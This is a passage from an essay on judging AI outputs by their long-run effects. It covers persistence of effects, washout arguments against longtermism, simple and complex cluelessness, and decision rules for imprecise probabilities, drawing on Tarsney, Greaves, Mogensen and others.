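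Even if chance is real, the maintainer can't use dissipation to learn whether the patch in fact made the world better, because dissipation concerns the probabilities of different histories. The history that actually follows may contain a disaster that would have been avoided without the patch, if there is a fact about that at all. Shiller's argument therefore helps only someone who judges acts by objective probabilities.

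His conclusion also covers only routine acts. He allows that some special acts clearly push the future in one direction and may keep doing so indefinitely. A chatbot's advice about a television is surely routine in this sense, but a change to how every computer reads dates may not be.

### When a difference lasts

The two coins can serve as a model of anything that has two states and some chance of switching between them. Suppose that the voter's town either has a railway or doesn't, and that in each council term there is a 10% chance of a reversal: an existing line closes, or a town without a line builds one. The vote decides which state the town starts in. Let D be the difference the vote makes to the probability that the town has a railway. D starts at 1 and changes each term according to

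D(next term) = D × (1 − a − b),

where a is the probability that an existing line closes and b is the probability that a town without a line builds one. Here a and b are both 0.1, so D shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each term. After 20 terms it is about 1%.

The difference can fade even if a railway, once built, can never close (a = 0). With b = 0.1, D shrinks by 10% each term, and only 12% of it remains after 20 terms, because by then a town that had voted no would probably have built a railway anyway. D lasts only if both a and b are small. If each is 0.001, 96% of D remains after 20 terms.

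An act has a lasting effect only if the state it brings about lasts and the state that would have existed without it would also have lasted. Tarsney calls these requirements persistence and complement persistence in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. People who predict the long-run effects of an output can easily forget the second requirement, because they can observe a town that voted for a railway but not what the same town would have become if it had voted no.

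Some things have no tendency to return to where they were. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values get better or worse at random, one step at a time, with equal probability. If somebody improves them by one step today, the expected quality of the society's values is one step higher at every later date, although no state has been locked in. This complicates Shiller's remark that the first step of a random walk makes little difference to the expected final position. After 10,000 steps, someone who began with a step forward is only 0.8 percentage points more likely to be ahead of the starting point than someone who began with a step back, because the possible positions are so widely spread. But their expected positions are still exactly two steps apart. An effect can therefore fade by Shiller's measure and still add its full amount to expected value, if someone knew its direction to begin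 with.

### Tarsney's model of effects that later events undo

Tarsney uses the idea of persistence to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their acts affect the far future. In his example, a donor can spend $1 million on public health in the developing world or on reducing the risk of human extinction, for instance through research on new pathogens. The first option would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year in full health, if saving a life costs about $3,000 and gives the person 30 more years of healthy life. For the second option, Tarsney counts only the benefits that come at least a thousand years from now.

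The grant slightly raises the probability that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now. That difference lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. The civilisation might destroy itself, or, if humans had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive and replace them. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

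If humanity stays on Earth and its numbers and welfare remain steady, the expected value of the grant is

EV = p · v · ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T,

which equals p · v · (1 − e^(−rT)) / r. Here v is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion quality-adjusted life years, and T is 500 million years, when the ageing Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. The grant raises the probability of survival by p. To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked on the problem for a thousand years, the probability would rise by one percentage point. He then credits the grant with its share of that labour, which makes p equal to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He regards this as far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

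In a second version, humanity begins to settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney replaces v with v + w · n(t), where n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t and w is the yearly value of the people living around each. The number of settled stars grows roughly as the cube of time, so each tenfold fall in r can multiply the grant's value by up to ten thousand.

| Average frequency of nullifying events | Value of the extinction grant if humanity stays on Earth (health grant = 1) | Value if humanity settles other stars (health grant = 1) |
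|---|---|---|
| One per 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| One per 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| One per million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| One per 100 million years | 1.2 | 449 billion |

If humanity settles the stars, the extinction grant does better than the health grant as long as nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold is about once every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the first condition is plausible but uncertain and the second is extremely demanding, though less cautious assumptions make the second much easier to meet. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and civilisation produces a hundred times as much value as it does now, the extinction grant does better even if a nullifying event happens about every 170 years.

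Tarsney then accounts for his uncertainty about the inputs. The extinction grant is worth at least 47 times the health grant if there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events will happen no more than once per million years. This makes him uneasy, because the advantage depends on a one-in-a-million combination of assumptions, and the grant itself would almost certainly change nothing. He concludes that longtermism survives the test for someone willing to maximise expected value even when tiny probabilities of vast rewards determine the answer. For anyone else, the result depends on which empirical assumptions they accept.

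The same arithmetic applies to ordinary outputs. When the yearly benefit is steady and the end date is remote, the expected total is the yearly benefit divided by r. Suppose the patch saves its users 1,000 hours a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone rewrites the library, the expected total is about 10,000 hours, and if the chance is 1%, it is about 100,000. An evaluator who knows the yearly benefit could still be wrong about the total by a factor of ten because she does not know how often people rewrite libraries.

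Tarsney expects changes to institutions or social values to have higher nullification rates than preventing extinction, since people can more easily undo them later or achieve them anyway. This group includes the voter's railway and nearly everything that follows predictably from a chatbot's advice. But a nullifying event ends only the intended difference. If someone rewrites the library in 2031, the new version doesn't undo the old one's effects on which children were conceived.

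### The billion-year future

*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) gives three arguments that we cannot justifiably expect any action people can take today to have a non-negligible good influence on events more than a billion years from now.

Schwitzgebel thinks that the universe may well last for ever and that almost any act, even raising a hand, would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. If someone assigns this any probability above zero, the expected value of every act becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Giving a million dollars to charity then has no higher expected value than using it to burn down a neighbour's house. An evaluator can avoid the problem by ignoring everything after some date, but Schwitzgebel replies that anyone who justifies this by our ignorance of what happens after the last stars burn out has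 to explain why ignorance does not justify a much earlier cutoff.

Another argument is that people have no idea which acts would improve the world a billion years from now. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with an argument for nuclear war that he does not endorse. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everybody, but frightens the survivors into being more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would then be 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it. He argues that such stories are easy to invent and put numbers on, and that nobody has a good way to tell which of them are true.

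Schwitzgebel's remaining argument doesn't depend on ignorance about whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad. If a good effect has a 50% chance of washing out in each century, the probability that it lasts for a billion years is 1 in 2 to the power of ten million. Schwitzgebel also tries numbers much more favorable to longtermists, in which the effect survives the first 10,000 years and then has a 1% chance of washing out per million years. Even then, it has only a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

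This is compatible with more of Tarsney's case than it may seem. A 1% chance of washing out per million years amounts to an average of one nullifying event per 100 million years, and at that rate the extinction grant in Tarsney's space model is worth 449 billion times the health grant. About 99% of that value comes in the first billion years, because the settled region is already enormous by the end of them. Tarsney thinks there is some reason to be a longtermist on a scale of thousands or millions of years instead of billions. The two philosophers disagree mainly about whether small probabilities of enormous benefits should count, and setting a date after which to ignore effects would not resolve that.

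Schwitzgebel limits his conclusion to the very distant future. He thinks people should care about the next thousand years and can make humble guesses about them, but that guessing becomes useless somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now. His own example of a 50% loss per century is more pessimistic, since it gives an effect about one chance in a thousand of lasting a thousand years. The same compounding applies over much shorter periods to the effects of a patch or a piece of advice. If an effect has a one-in-five chance of being overtaken each year, about 11% of such effects last ten years and about 1% last twenty.

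### What could make the effects of an AI output last

If an effect lasts only when both the state an output brings about and the state that would have come about without it are hard to leave, some AI outputs should have much longer effects than others.

Code may last because other code depends on it. If ten thousand programs use the library, anyone who changes its behaviour has to repair those programs or persuade their maintainers to do so. But other programmers also want a faster way to read dates, and one of them would probably have written it within a few years, so the speed gained from the patch would count only for those years.

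An arbitrary choice could make a longer-lasting difference. Suppose the agent must decide whether the library reads 03/04 as 3 April or 4 March. Other programs would come to rely on whichever it chose, making the choice hard to change later. Shiller lists the usual gauge of railway tracks among the things that make no social or moral difference, and most coding conventions are probably similar. They last partly because nobody has a strong reason to change them. Security flaws, however, matter a great deal and can persist until somebody notices them.

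Text may last if developers use it to train later models. Suppose a chatbot's mistaken date for a battle appears on a web page, a later model learns the date from that page, and its users publish it again. Whether the error spreads or dies out depends on how many new copies each copy leads to, on average, in the next generation of training data. If the average is 0.8, a hundred copies fall to about one after 20 generations, and if it is 1.1, they grow to about 670. Filtering or deduplicating the data lowers the average, as does readers checking the date. The average could be above one for a plausible error on an obscure subject, where few other pages contradict it, and well below one for an error about a famous battle.

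When millions of people receive the same answer, its effects on them are correlated, so they cancel out less than independent effects would. Suppose a million people ask how to invest their savings, and each reply makes the person better or worse off by one unit. If a million human advisers make independent errors, the net effect is typically about 800 units, but if one model makes the same error every time, the net effect is a million units. The shared error is also easier to detect, because an evaluator can compare a million people who received one answer with others who received a different one. But the evaluator has to make that comparison while the effect can still be traced and before everyone receives the same answer.

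A shared answer also weakens Shiller's comparison with shuffling. Moving one card before a shuffle doesn't change the odds afterwards, but removing all the diamonds does. If a model persuades millions of voters to favour railways, chance events in their separate lives will change who marries whom, but they don't tend to erase the shift in opinion. That shift lasts only as long as people keep the opinion or pass it on, and a new version of the model may push the other way.

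In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill sets three conditions for an effect to avoid washing out: it could easily not have happened, it should be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must predictably change the expected value of the future. In a summary of the paper for Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he suggests several developments that could meet these conditions, including institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, a worldwide concentration of power and the settlement of space. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but he isn't very confident that these events will occur.

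An AI system that helped write the founding rules of such an institution might produce an output with very long-lasting effects. A date convention could meet the first condition and last for decades, but nobody can say whether reading 03/04 as 3 April makes the distant future better or worse.

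## Unknown effects with no reason to favour either side

An evaluator who uses the expected-value criterion may need to know only whether a distant effect is more probable after one output than after the other, not which date convention will make the distant future better. If the effect is equally probable after both, it gives her no reason to prefer either, however large it is.

Greaves develops this reply in *Cluelessness*. Suppose a chatbot could send the same answer now or three seconds later. Anyone can invent a story in which the prompt answer leads, through a street crossing and a changed conception, to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, while the slow answer does not. The story is just as plausible with the two answers exchanged. If the first version has probability p, the second should have probability p too. Let L be the loss the dictator would cause. The two stories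 then change the expected value of answering promptly, compared with answering slowly, by

p × (−L) + p × (+L) = 0.

The sum is zero for any p and any L, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate either. The same holds for every distant effect that has an equally plausible opposite of the same size. This kind of ignorance is called simple cluelessness. If all the evaluator's ignorance is of this kind, the difference in expected value depends entirely on foreseeable effects, which here amount to three seconds of the user's time.

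The claim that unseen effects cancel in expectation is different from the claim that they actually cancel, which the random walk showed to be false. A fair bet of a million pounds on a coin toss has an expected value of zero, but anyone who takes it either wins or loses a million pounds.

The philosopher Fred Feldman argued that people know even less about expected value than about actual value, because comparing two acts would require knowing the full expected value of each. Greaves answers that only the difference between the two values is needed. An evaluator comparing two outputs can therefore ignore any long-run effect that is equally probable under both.

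### Whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities

Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which he thinks is false. Greaves accepts that it needs some such rule. The mirror-image stories show only that nobody has more reason to believe one than the other. Without a rule that turns equal reasons into equal probabilities, nobody could criticise an evaluator who was 90% confident, for no reason, that the prompt answer leads to the dictator.

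The principle can give several answers to the same question. In an example from Greaves's lecture slides, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and the question is how probable it is that the cover is red. The cover is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of 1/2, but it is also either red, green, blue, yellow or something else, which suggests 1/5. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, where a partition is a way of dividing up the possibilities so that exactly one of them is true.

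Restricting the principle to natural partitions does not clearly solve the problem, because neither way of dividing the books seems especially natural, and it is not obvious whether turquoise is a colour of its own or a kind of blue. The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a maintainer knows only that a program takes between one and two seconds to process a file. If she spreads her probability evenly over the possible times, the probability of a time under 1.5 seconds is 1/2. If she spreads it evenly over the possible speeds, from half a file to one file per second, the probability is 2/3. Time and speed are equally natural ways to describe the program.

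Greaves thinks many philosophers go too far in concluding that the principle is false and that probabilities should come from observed frequencies or from knowledge of how something works. The paradoxes refute the principle in its most general form, but narrower versions could still be true, since almost any true principle is a special case of a more general one that is false. People already rely on some of these. Someone who knows only that a coin has a head and a tail should give each a probability of 1/2, without knowing whether the coin is fair. Similarly, a medical researcher who uses trial results to calculate the probability that a drug works has to start from some probability before the trial, usually a "flat" one that favours no possibility. Greaves argues that anyone who rejected all reasoning of this kind would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about which treatments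 are likely to help.

Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restricted principle for most cases of interest. The claim is that some cases, including the mirror-image stories, are clear without it. There is good reason to think so, because each story has exactly one counterpart, which differs only in which answer comes first. The book paradox arises because one can divide "not red" into green, blue and yellow while leaving "red" whole. But if somebody divides the story about the prompt answer into a version with a bus and a version with a taxi, the story about the slow answer divides in the same way, and the two sides stay equal.

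An evaluator who tries to avoid the principle by leaving unknown effects out still needs a similar defence, because leaving them out adds zero for them, as equal probabilities would. This approach does sensibly require anyone who wants to count unknown effects against an output to show first that they are more probable after it.

A different objection is that cases with perfect mirror images hardly exist. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes. In the earlier example, the old lady whom a stranger helps across the road may tell her grandchildren about it, and children who hear such stories may grow up to be more charitable and give money to causes whose long-run effects are disputed. The opposite effect, in which the story makes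 the children meaner, is much less plausible.

This does show that an ordinary act can have effects without an equally plausible mirror image, but the distinction still holds if it applies to effects instead of whole acts. The effects of the stranger delaying traffic by a few seconds still have a perfect mirror image, but those of the example he sets don't. If there are only reasons to expect the example to make people kinder, an evaluator can count that as a foreseeable benefit. Serious difficulty, called complex cluelessness, arises only when there are also reasons to expect harm and no clear way to weigh the two. For AI outputs, the effects of the exact second at which a reply arrives are usually like those of the traffic delay, while the effects of what the reply says may be like those of the example.

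### The drop in the ocean

Lenman has another objection, which would remain even if the probabilities were equal. He thinks that if the foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny part of its actual consequences, they can give a consequentialist only an extremely weak reason to act. In his example, a commander planning the Allied landings in France in 1944 must choose between two beaches. One is probably much better than the other, and the future of civilisation depends on the choice, but he has no military reason to prefer either. He does know that landing on the first beach will break a dog's leg. Lenman doubts that this should decide the choice.

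The reply in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, that unknown stakes do not weaken a known reason, applies to a dog's leg as well as to a life. Suppose, as before, that an output visibly saves one life and that the unseen difference between it and the alternative has a standard deviation of a thousand lives. Counting the visible life changes which output is better in only about one case in 2,500, but it adds one life to the output's total in every case, whatever the unseen effects are. Lenman's objection is persuasive only if the strength of a reason depends on how often it changes which output is better, and expected value doesn't depend on that.

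Lenman also objects to treating an expected value of zero that reflects total ignorance like one that reflects knowledge that nothing important will happen. The two situations do differ in how useful more information would be. A commander who knows that the beaches are equally good has no use for another reconnaissance flight, whereas a commander who knows that one beach is much better, but not which, has a strong reason to order one. But if no flight is possible, both commanders have the same reason to spare the dog.

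Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, changes the example so that landing on one beach will kill a hundred civilians and landing on the other will kill none. The commander should obviously choose the second beach, although he is just as ignorant about the war and the centuries after it. Cowen thinks the dog seems different because people make rough comparisons. Someone who considers Beethoven and Mozart roughly equal doesn't have to declare Beethoven the greater composer because a lovely two-minute piano piece of his turns up, though fifty new symphonies as good as the Fifth would justify doing so. On this view, great uncertainty about the future makes comparisons rougher, so only large visible benefits clearly settle them.

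Cowen's explanation of the intuition is plausible, but it doesn't justify ignoring the dog. If the two beaches have mirror-image prospects, their expected values are exactly equal apart from the dog, so even a small difference is enough to decide between them. Rough comparison is more appropriate when the reasons on each side differ in kind, as with the two composers.

Cowen also argues that complete ignorance about the important consequences is rare. If one beach would be better in a windstorm, and there is a small chance of a windstorm, the commander should choose that beach. Similarly, if two untested remedies would each cure between 300,000 and 600,000 of a million children with smallpox, and one is slightly more likely to cure more, doctors should use that one. This holds even if the possible range widens to anything between none and all of the children.

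Cowen's strongest example is a suicide bomber who wants to set off a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping the bomber would save millions of people and probably also improve the long run, since the explosion could encourage further attacks or lead to a wider collapse. For anyone who thinks the long run is impossible to estimate, Cowen adds that an asteroid might hit the Earth, in which case there would be no long run and only the short-term effects would matter. If every other scenario is incalculable, Cowen argues, we should decide based on this one. But this argument still assumes that the incalculable scenarios favour neither side, which is what the principle of indifference was supposed to establish.

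Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, doubts that large stakes solve the problem, because larger acts may have correspondingly larger hidden consequences. If the hidden effects are a thousand times the size of the visible ones for both a dog's broken leg and a bomb, the visible effects are equally poor guides to the actual outcome in both cases. But this is doubtful for effects on who is later born, because even a delay at a traffic light eventually changes the whole population, and a bomb cannot change more than that. The random part of an act's hidden effects may therefore be about as large for small acts as for big ones, which supports Cowen's argument. Big acts also have more effects that push consistently in one direction, however, and Burch-Brown's worry still applies to those.

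### What many conversations average out

By Cowen's standards, almost everything a chatbot does is small. Cowen counts making every American family $20 richer as a small event, and a good television recommendation is worth about that much to one family. Cowen accepts that many small benefits can add up to a big one, but says this doesn't help someone facing a choice that will never be repeated. The benefits can add up for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, because the choice settles how the chatbot will answer millions of people.

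Burch-Brown's own reply to Lenman is about choices of this kind. Even if nobody can foresee the full consequences of a single act, statistical theory gives good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can adopt strategies based on those patterns. A strategy might be a rule, a character trait or a habit of calculating expected utility, and people need not follow it consciously. A chatbot's strategy might be a tendency to ask what a user needs before recommending a product.

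To see how much repetition helps, suppose each good recommendation has a visible benefit of 1 and random unseen effects with a standard deviation of 1,000, independent of those of other recommendations. Over n conversations, the visible benefits add up to n, but the standard deviation of the summed unseen effects grows only to 1,000 × √n. The probability that the total is positive is Φ(√n / 1,000), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The middle column of the table gives the results.

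Suppose instead that each recommendation also has a small systematic effect, perhaps making the user slightly more or slightly less inclined to think her purchases through. The effect is worth 10 units per conversation and is either always good or always bad, but the developer doesn't know which. The last column gives the probability that the total is positive if the two possibilities are equally probable.

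| Number of conversations | Total is positive, random unseen effects only | Total is positive, with a systematic effect of unknown sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.04% | 50.04% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | practically 100% | 50% |

With enough conversations, random effects therefore stop being a problem even for the actual-value criterion. A systematic effect of unknown sign remains a problem, because it grows in proportion to the number of conversations, just as the visible benefit does. In this example the systematic effect is only a hundredth the size of the random ones, too small to notice in a single conversation, but after a million conversations it determines whether the chatbot has done more good than harm.

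If there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad, the expected benefit is still 1 per conversation, and an evaluator who uses expected value should still prefer the better recommendations. But she shouldn't think that a hundred million conversations have made her more likely to be right.

A developer can detect some systematic effects by randomly assigning users to different versions. With 80,000 users on each of two versions, only one of which had the effect, a difference of 10 units would be twice its standard error. But this works only if the effect shows up in outcomes that somebody records. Adding users doesn't help if the effect appears after fifty years.

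Burch-Brown notes that the law of large numbers applies only to events that behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution. Dice and the climate do, because the many small influences on them tend to cancel out. It is hard to say in general when this will happen. Assuming that it will is reasonable when a chatbot recommends a television to a stranger, but less so when a million users follow the same investment advice, since their results affect one another through prices.

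### What a late outcome reveals about an output

An evaluator can therefore grade outputs by their expected foreseeable effects despite simple cluelessness. A maintainer reviewing the patch should consider how much time it will save, how likely it is to contain a security flaw and how hard it will be to replace. The patch will also change which people are born, but she doesn't need to lower its grade for that, even if she somehow learns later that one of them will be a tyrant.

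A single late outcome is therefore also weak evidence about the quality of an output. Cowen compares choosing a policy to betting on a roulette wheel with a slight bias towards the number two. Two is the best bet, though it usually loses. Calling the bet foolish after watching one spin would be the same mistake as judging the advice Bob received by his twenty minutes of pain.

The job advice shows how weak the evidence from one outcome can be. Suppose that 55% of people who receive good career advice have a good decade, compared with 45% of people who receive bad advice. If an evaluator initially thinks the advice is equally likely to be good or bad, learning that the user had a bad decade should lower the probability that it was good only to 45%, and learning that the user had a good decade should raise it only to 55%. If a hundred people received the same advice and sixty had a good decade,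 the probability would rise to about 98%, assuming that their fortunes were independent. Outcomes like these can support a judgment about a type of advice, but a developer who rewarded a model for each user's decade separately would mostly be rewarding luck.

A late outcome can be much more informative if it leads someone to discover a feature of the output. Suppose an intruder breaks into a company through the patched library, and investigators find that the patch fails to check the length of a date. The break-in may have been bad luck, since perhaps nobody would have looked for the flaw. But the check was already missing when the agent wrote the patch, and a reviewer could have found this with an ordinary test. The maintainer can now mark the patch down for the missing check, and would have been right to do so even without the break-in.

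## Unknown effects with reasons on both sides

An evaluator can leave out the effects of a reply arriving three seconds late because she has no particular reason to expect them to be good or bad. For many other effects she does have particular reasons, and they conflict. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives three conditions for this predicament, complex cluelessness, in a choice between two acts:

1. Some reasons suggest that the unforeseeable consequences of one act tend systematically to be much better than those of the other.
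2. Other reasons suggest the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it near the top because the nets prevent deaths among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children. Parents who expect their children to survive may also have fewer. The combined effect on everyone else may be far larger than the benefit to the child, and people disagree about whether it is good.

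*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) describes the disagreement in more detail. Some studies find that falling birth rates fully offset the lives saved, and others find only a partial offset. Any population growth may put more strain on wildlife and make it harder for poor countries to develop. But larger populations have tended to produce more inventions, and some philosophers think that extra lives worth living are good in themselves. Greaves, drawing on Emily Clough, also worries that when foreign donors pay for health care, governments may provide less of it and citizens may stop demanding it.

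The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because it applies only when the possibilities mirror each other, as in the stories about the prompt and slow answers. The arguments that the world has too many people concern habitats and food, while the arguments that it has too few concern inventions and the value of a life. Greaves argues that no plausible principle requires equal probabilities whenever the arguments for and against a claim are inconclusive. For example, a juror who finds both lawyers' arguments inconclusive has no reason to put the probability of guilt at exactly one half.

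### A student who asks for code

Suppose a student asks an AI assistant for help with a programming exercise. The assistant can write the code or give only hints. Writing the code is better by 1 now, because the student finishes sooner. Its later effects, compared with those of hints, are worth −10 if the student loses skill and +10 if she uses the time well. If the probability of lost skill is p, the expected advantage of writing the code is

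1 + p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 10 = 1 + 10(1 − 2p).

The numbers are invented, but the structure matches Greaves's conditions. Students learn by struggling with exercises, but also by reading good code and moving on to harder projects.

An orthodox Bayesian holds that a rational person has a single exact probability for every claim, so the evaluator should settle on a value for p and calculate. If p is 0.5, the assistant should write the code, and if p is 0.6, it should give hints. Greaves allows that this may be right, but explores the alternative that evidence this mixed calls for imprecise credences. The evaluator's beliefs are then represented by a set of probability functions, which leaves out a function only if the evidence favours another over it. Suppose the functions in her set give p every value from 0.4 to 0.7. She then has no single average to calculate with, as she would if she thought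 p was equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

| Probability of lost skill (p) | Advantage of writing the code if it is better by 1 now | Advantage of writing the code if it is better by 5 now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +3 | +7 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +5 |
| 0.55 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.6 | −1 | +3 |
| 0.7 | −3 | +1 |

Maximality is a decision rule for someone with a set of probability functions. It permits an option unless some other option has higher expected value on every function in the set. If writing the code is better by 1 now, it has higher expected value on some functions and lower on others, so the assistant may either write the code or give only hints. If it is better by 5 now, it has higher expected value on every function, so giving only hints is wrong. In this example, any immediate gain above 4 is enough to make writing the code the only permissible option. Complex cluelessness therefore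 prevents a verdict only when the immediate difference is too small to outweigh the disputed effects.

Greaves compares maximality, which she calls the liberal criterion, with two others. A stricter criterion makes an option permissible only if no alternative does better on any function in the set. Under it, neither writing the code nor giving hints is permissible, because hints do better at 0.7 and writing the code does better at 0.4, so the assistant acts wrongly whatever it does. The third criterion says that if an option is best on some functions but not on others, it is indeterminate whether it is permissible.

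Greaves wants to explain why people feel so uncomfortable in these situations. Buridan's ass, a donkey in an old philosophical story, starves because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay, but a sensible donkey would just pick one. If both answers to the student are permissible, or both are impermissible, it seems the assistant could also just pick one. Greaves's preliminary view is therefore that indeterminacy is the most promising explanation of the discomfort.

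Maximality treats the student's case differently from the donkey's in one respect. If somebody adds a carrot to one pile of hay, the donkey should choose that pile. But if the immediate gain from writing the code rises from 1 to 1.5, the expected advantage runs from +3.5 to −2.5, so maximality still allows either answer. Neither answer is better, but they are not equally good either, because the extra gain would then have made writing the code better.

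### Malaria nets or a child's wish

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. If nothing else matters, the Against Malaria Foundation seems the obvious choice.

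Mogensen argues that almost all of the difference in expected value comes from effects on the distant future, including the risk of human extinction. He cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that figure, a donation that saves one life would do more harm than good in expectation if it also raised the probability of extinction by more than one in 10¹⁶. Saving children affects population, the environment and the pace of invention, and nobody can say with that precision how any of these affects the risk.

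Mogensen concludes that a rational person's set of probability functions should be wide enough to include at least one on which the wish is the better use of the money. Under maximality, someone who cares only about doing the most good is then not required to prefer either the malaria charity or the wish. He admits that he can't prove the set must be this wide and that he relies largely on intuition here. He expects the result to extend to similar health charities, and doubts that projects to reduce extinction risk would do better, since there is little evidence that they work.

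Mogensen doesn't believe the conclusion. He is inclined to think the usual ranking is correct, but doesn't know how to defend it without understating how uncertain people are. In the comments on *Summary*, an online outline of his paper, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that a benevolent person surely could not just as well support a "For Malaria Foundation". He thinks it is better to reject the intuition that we need very imprecise credences than to accept this result. Mogensen replies that one of the premises is probably false. He suspects maximality, because it gives too much influence to the probability functions on which the nets do harm.

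Other commenters object that Make-A-Wish doesn't give anyone malaria, and that rejecting a premise because its conclusion is unwelcome may be motivated reasoning. It can be reasonable to reject a premise if we are surer that its conclusion is false than that the premise is true. But people are certain that spreading malaria is wrong largely because of the undisputed harm to its victims, so their certainty is weak evidence that anyone knows how the deaths of children affect the next million years.

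### Settling on one number

Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, distinguishes finding a question difficult from being clueless about it. He says he often has no idea how to answer a hard empirical question, but that calling people clueless about it means claiming that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgment, however carefully they investigated. He also argues that the evidence may support an exact probability even if no one can describe a procedure for finding it.

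A commenter asks Chappell to imagine an "Anti-Richard" who considers the same arguments and concludes that starting a nuclear war would be good in the long run, and asks why we should trust one of them more than the other. Chappell replies that sceptics can ask the same question about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that the only answer is to look at the arguments and judge. The commenter points out that people who misjudge the danger of cliffs tend to die, which gives us a reason to trust common judgments about cliffs. Nothing has similarly weeded out bad judgments about the next million years. This is a good reply, and it leaves room for confidence about effects that people regularly see, such as whether a student who copies her homework can pass the exam.

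Chappell also proposes weighting each probability function in the set by its plausibility and then averaging them. In the student's case, equal weights on every value from 0.4 to 0.7 give an average of 0.55, at which the two answers tie, so the verdict depends on how the evaluator departs from equal weights. If she finds 0.45 more plausible than 0.65, as she may well after years of teaching programming, she has a reason to tell the assistant to write the code. If she has no such impression, any departure from equal weights is arbitrary, and the equal weights are arguably arbitrary too.

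Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks people nearly always have such impressions. He objects that under maximality a single function can block a comparison that holds on all the others. Suppose the evaluator's set runs from 0.4 to 0.54. Writing the code is then better by at least 0.2 on every function, so the assistant should write it. If she adds one function with p = 0.56, either answer becomes permissible. Nobody can tell by introspection whether her set stops at 0.54 or 0.56, so Lewis doubts that a rule this sensitive to the boundary is much use.

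One could make the verdict a matter of degree. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in an essay competition for criticisms of cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), proposes dividing the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. A score above 1 means that writing the code wins on every function in the set. If hints are worth exactly 0, writing the code scores 1.14 when the set stops at 0.54 and 0.88 when it stops at 0.56. The two scores are close, but under maximality the same change turns a requirement to write the code into a free choice.

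Maximality answers a yes-or-no question, whether to prefer one option to another, and Mogensen finds it unclear what a graded answer would mean. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, thinks the boundaries of people's sets are too fuzzy to support even a graded verdict. Clifton's view seems too pessimistic for the student's case, since a score that moves from 1.14 to 0.88 still clearly favours writing the code. But it seems right for the distant future, where no one can say even roughly where the set ends.

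### Probabilities that further inquiry would change

Lewis thinks complex cluelessness doesn't depend on imprecise credences. Suppose he spends a few minutes thinking about the long-run effects of malaria nets and guesses that they balance out. If he still guessed this after a thousand years of thought, he should act on the guess. His mistake is to stop after a few minutes when so much depends on the answer and more thought would probably change it.

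Lewis calls a probability fragile if further inquiry would probably change it, and resilient otherwise. In simple cluelessness, probabilities are resilient, because nobody will ever work out, for example, which second to send a reply to prevent a dictator. In complex cluelessness, they are fragile. An hour's thought about whether economic growth is good in the long run might change one's best guess, even if it hardly reduced the uncertainty. So Lewis recommends spending less effort on refining estimates of the deaths that bed nets prevent and more on questions like growth, which are harder but matter more.

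Under this approach, the assistant's developer could study students before deciding. But if her credences are imprecise, new evidence may help less than one would expect, a problem known as belief inertia. Suppose two functions in her set both start at p = 0.7, but one treats this estimate as if it came from 20 earlier students and the other as if it came from 1,000. If she then follows 100 students and finds that 20 lost skill, the first function falls to (14 + 20) / 120, or 0.28, but the second falls only to (700 + 20) / 1,100, or 0.65. Because 0.65 is above the break-even point of 0.55, maximality still doesn't require the assistant to write the code. Excluding the second function would solve the problem, but Lewis thinks that excluding functions for this reason looks ad hoc. An orthodox Bayesian also has to decide how strongly to hold her starting estimate, but a single possibility that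 responds slowly to evidence won't prevent a verdict if she considers it implausible.

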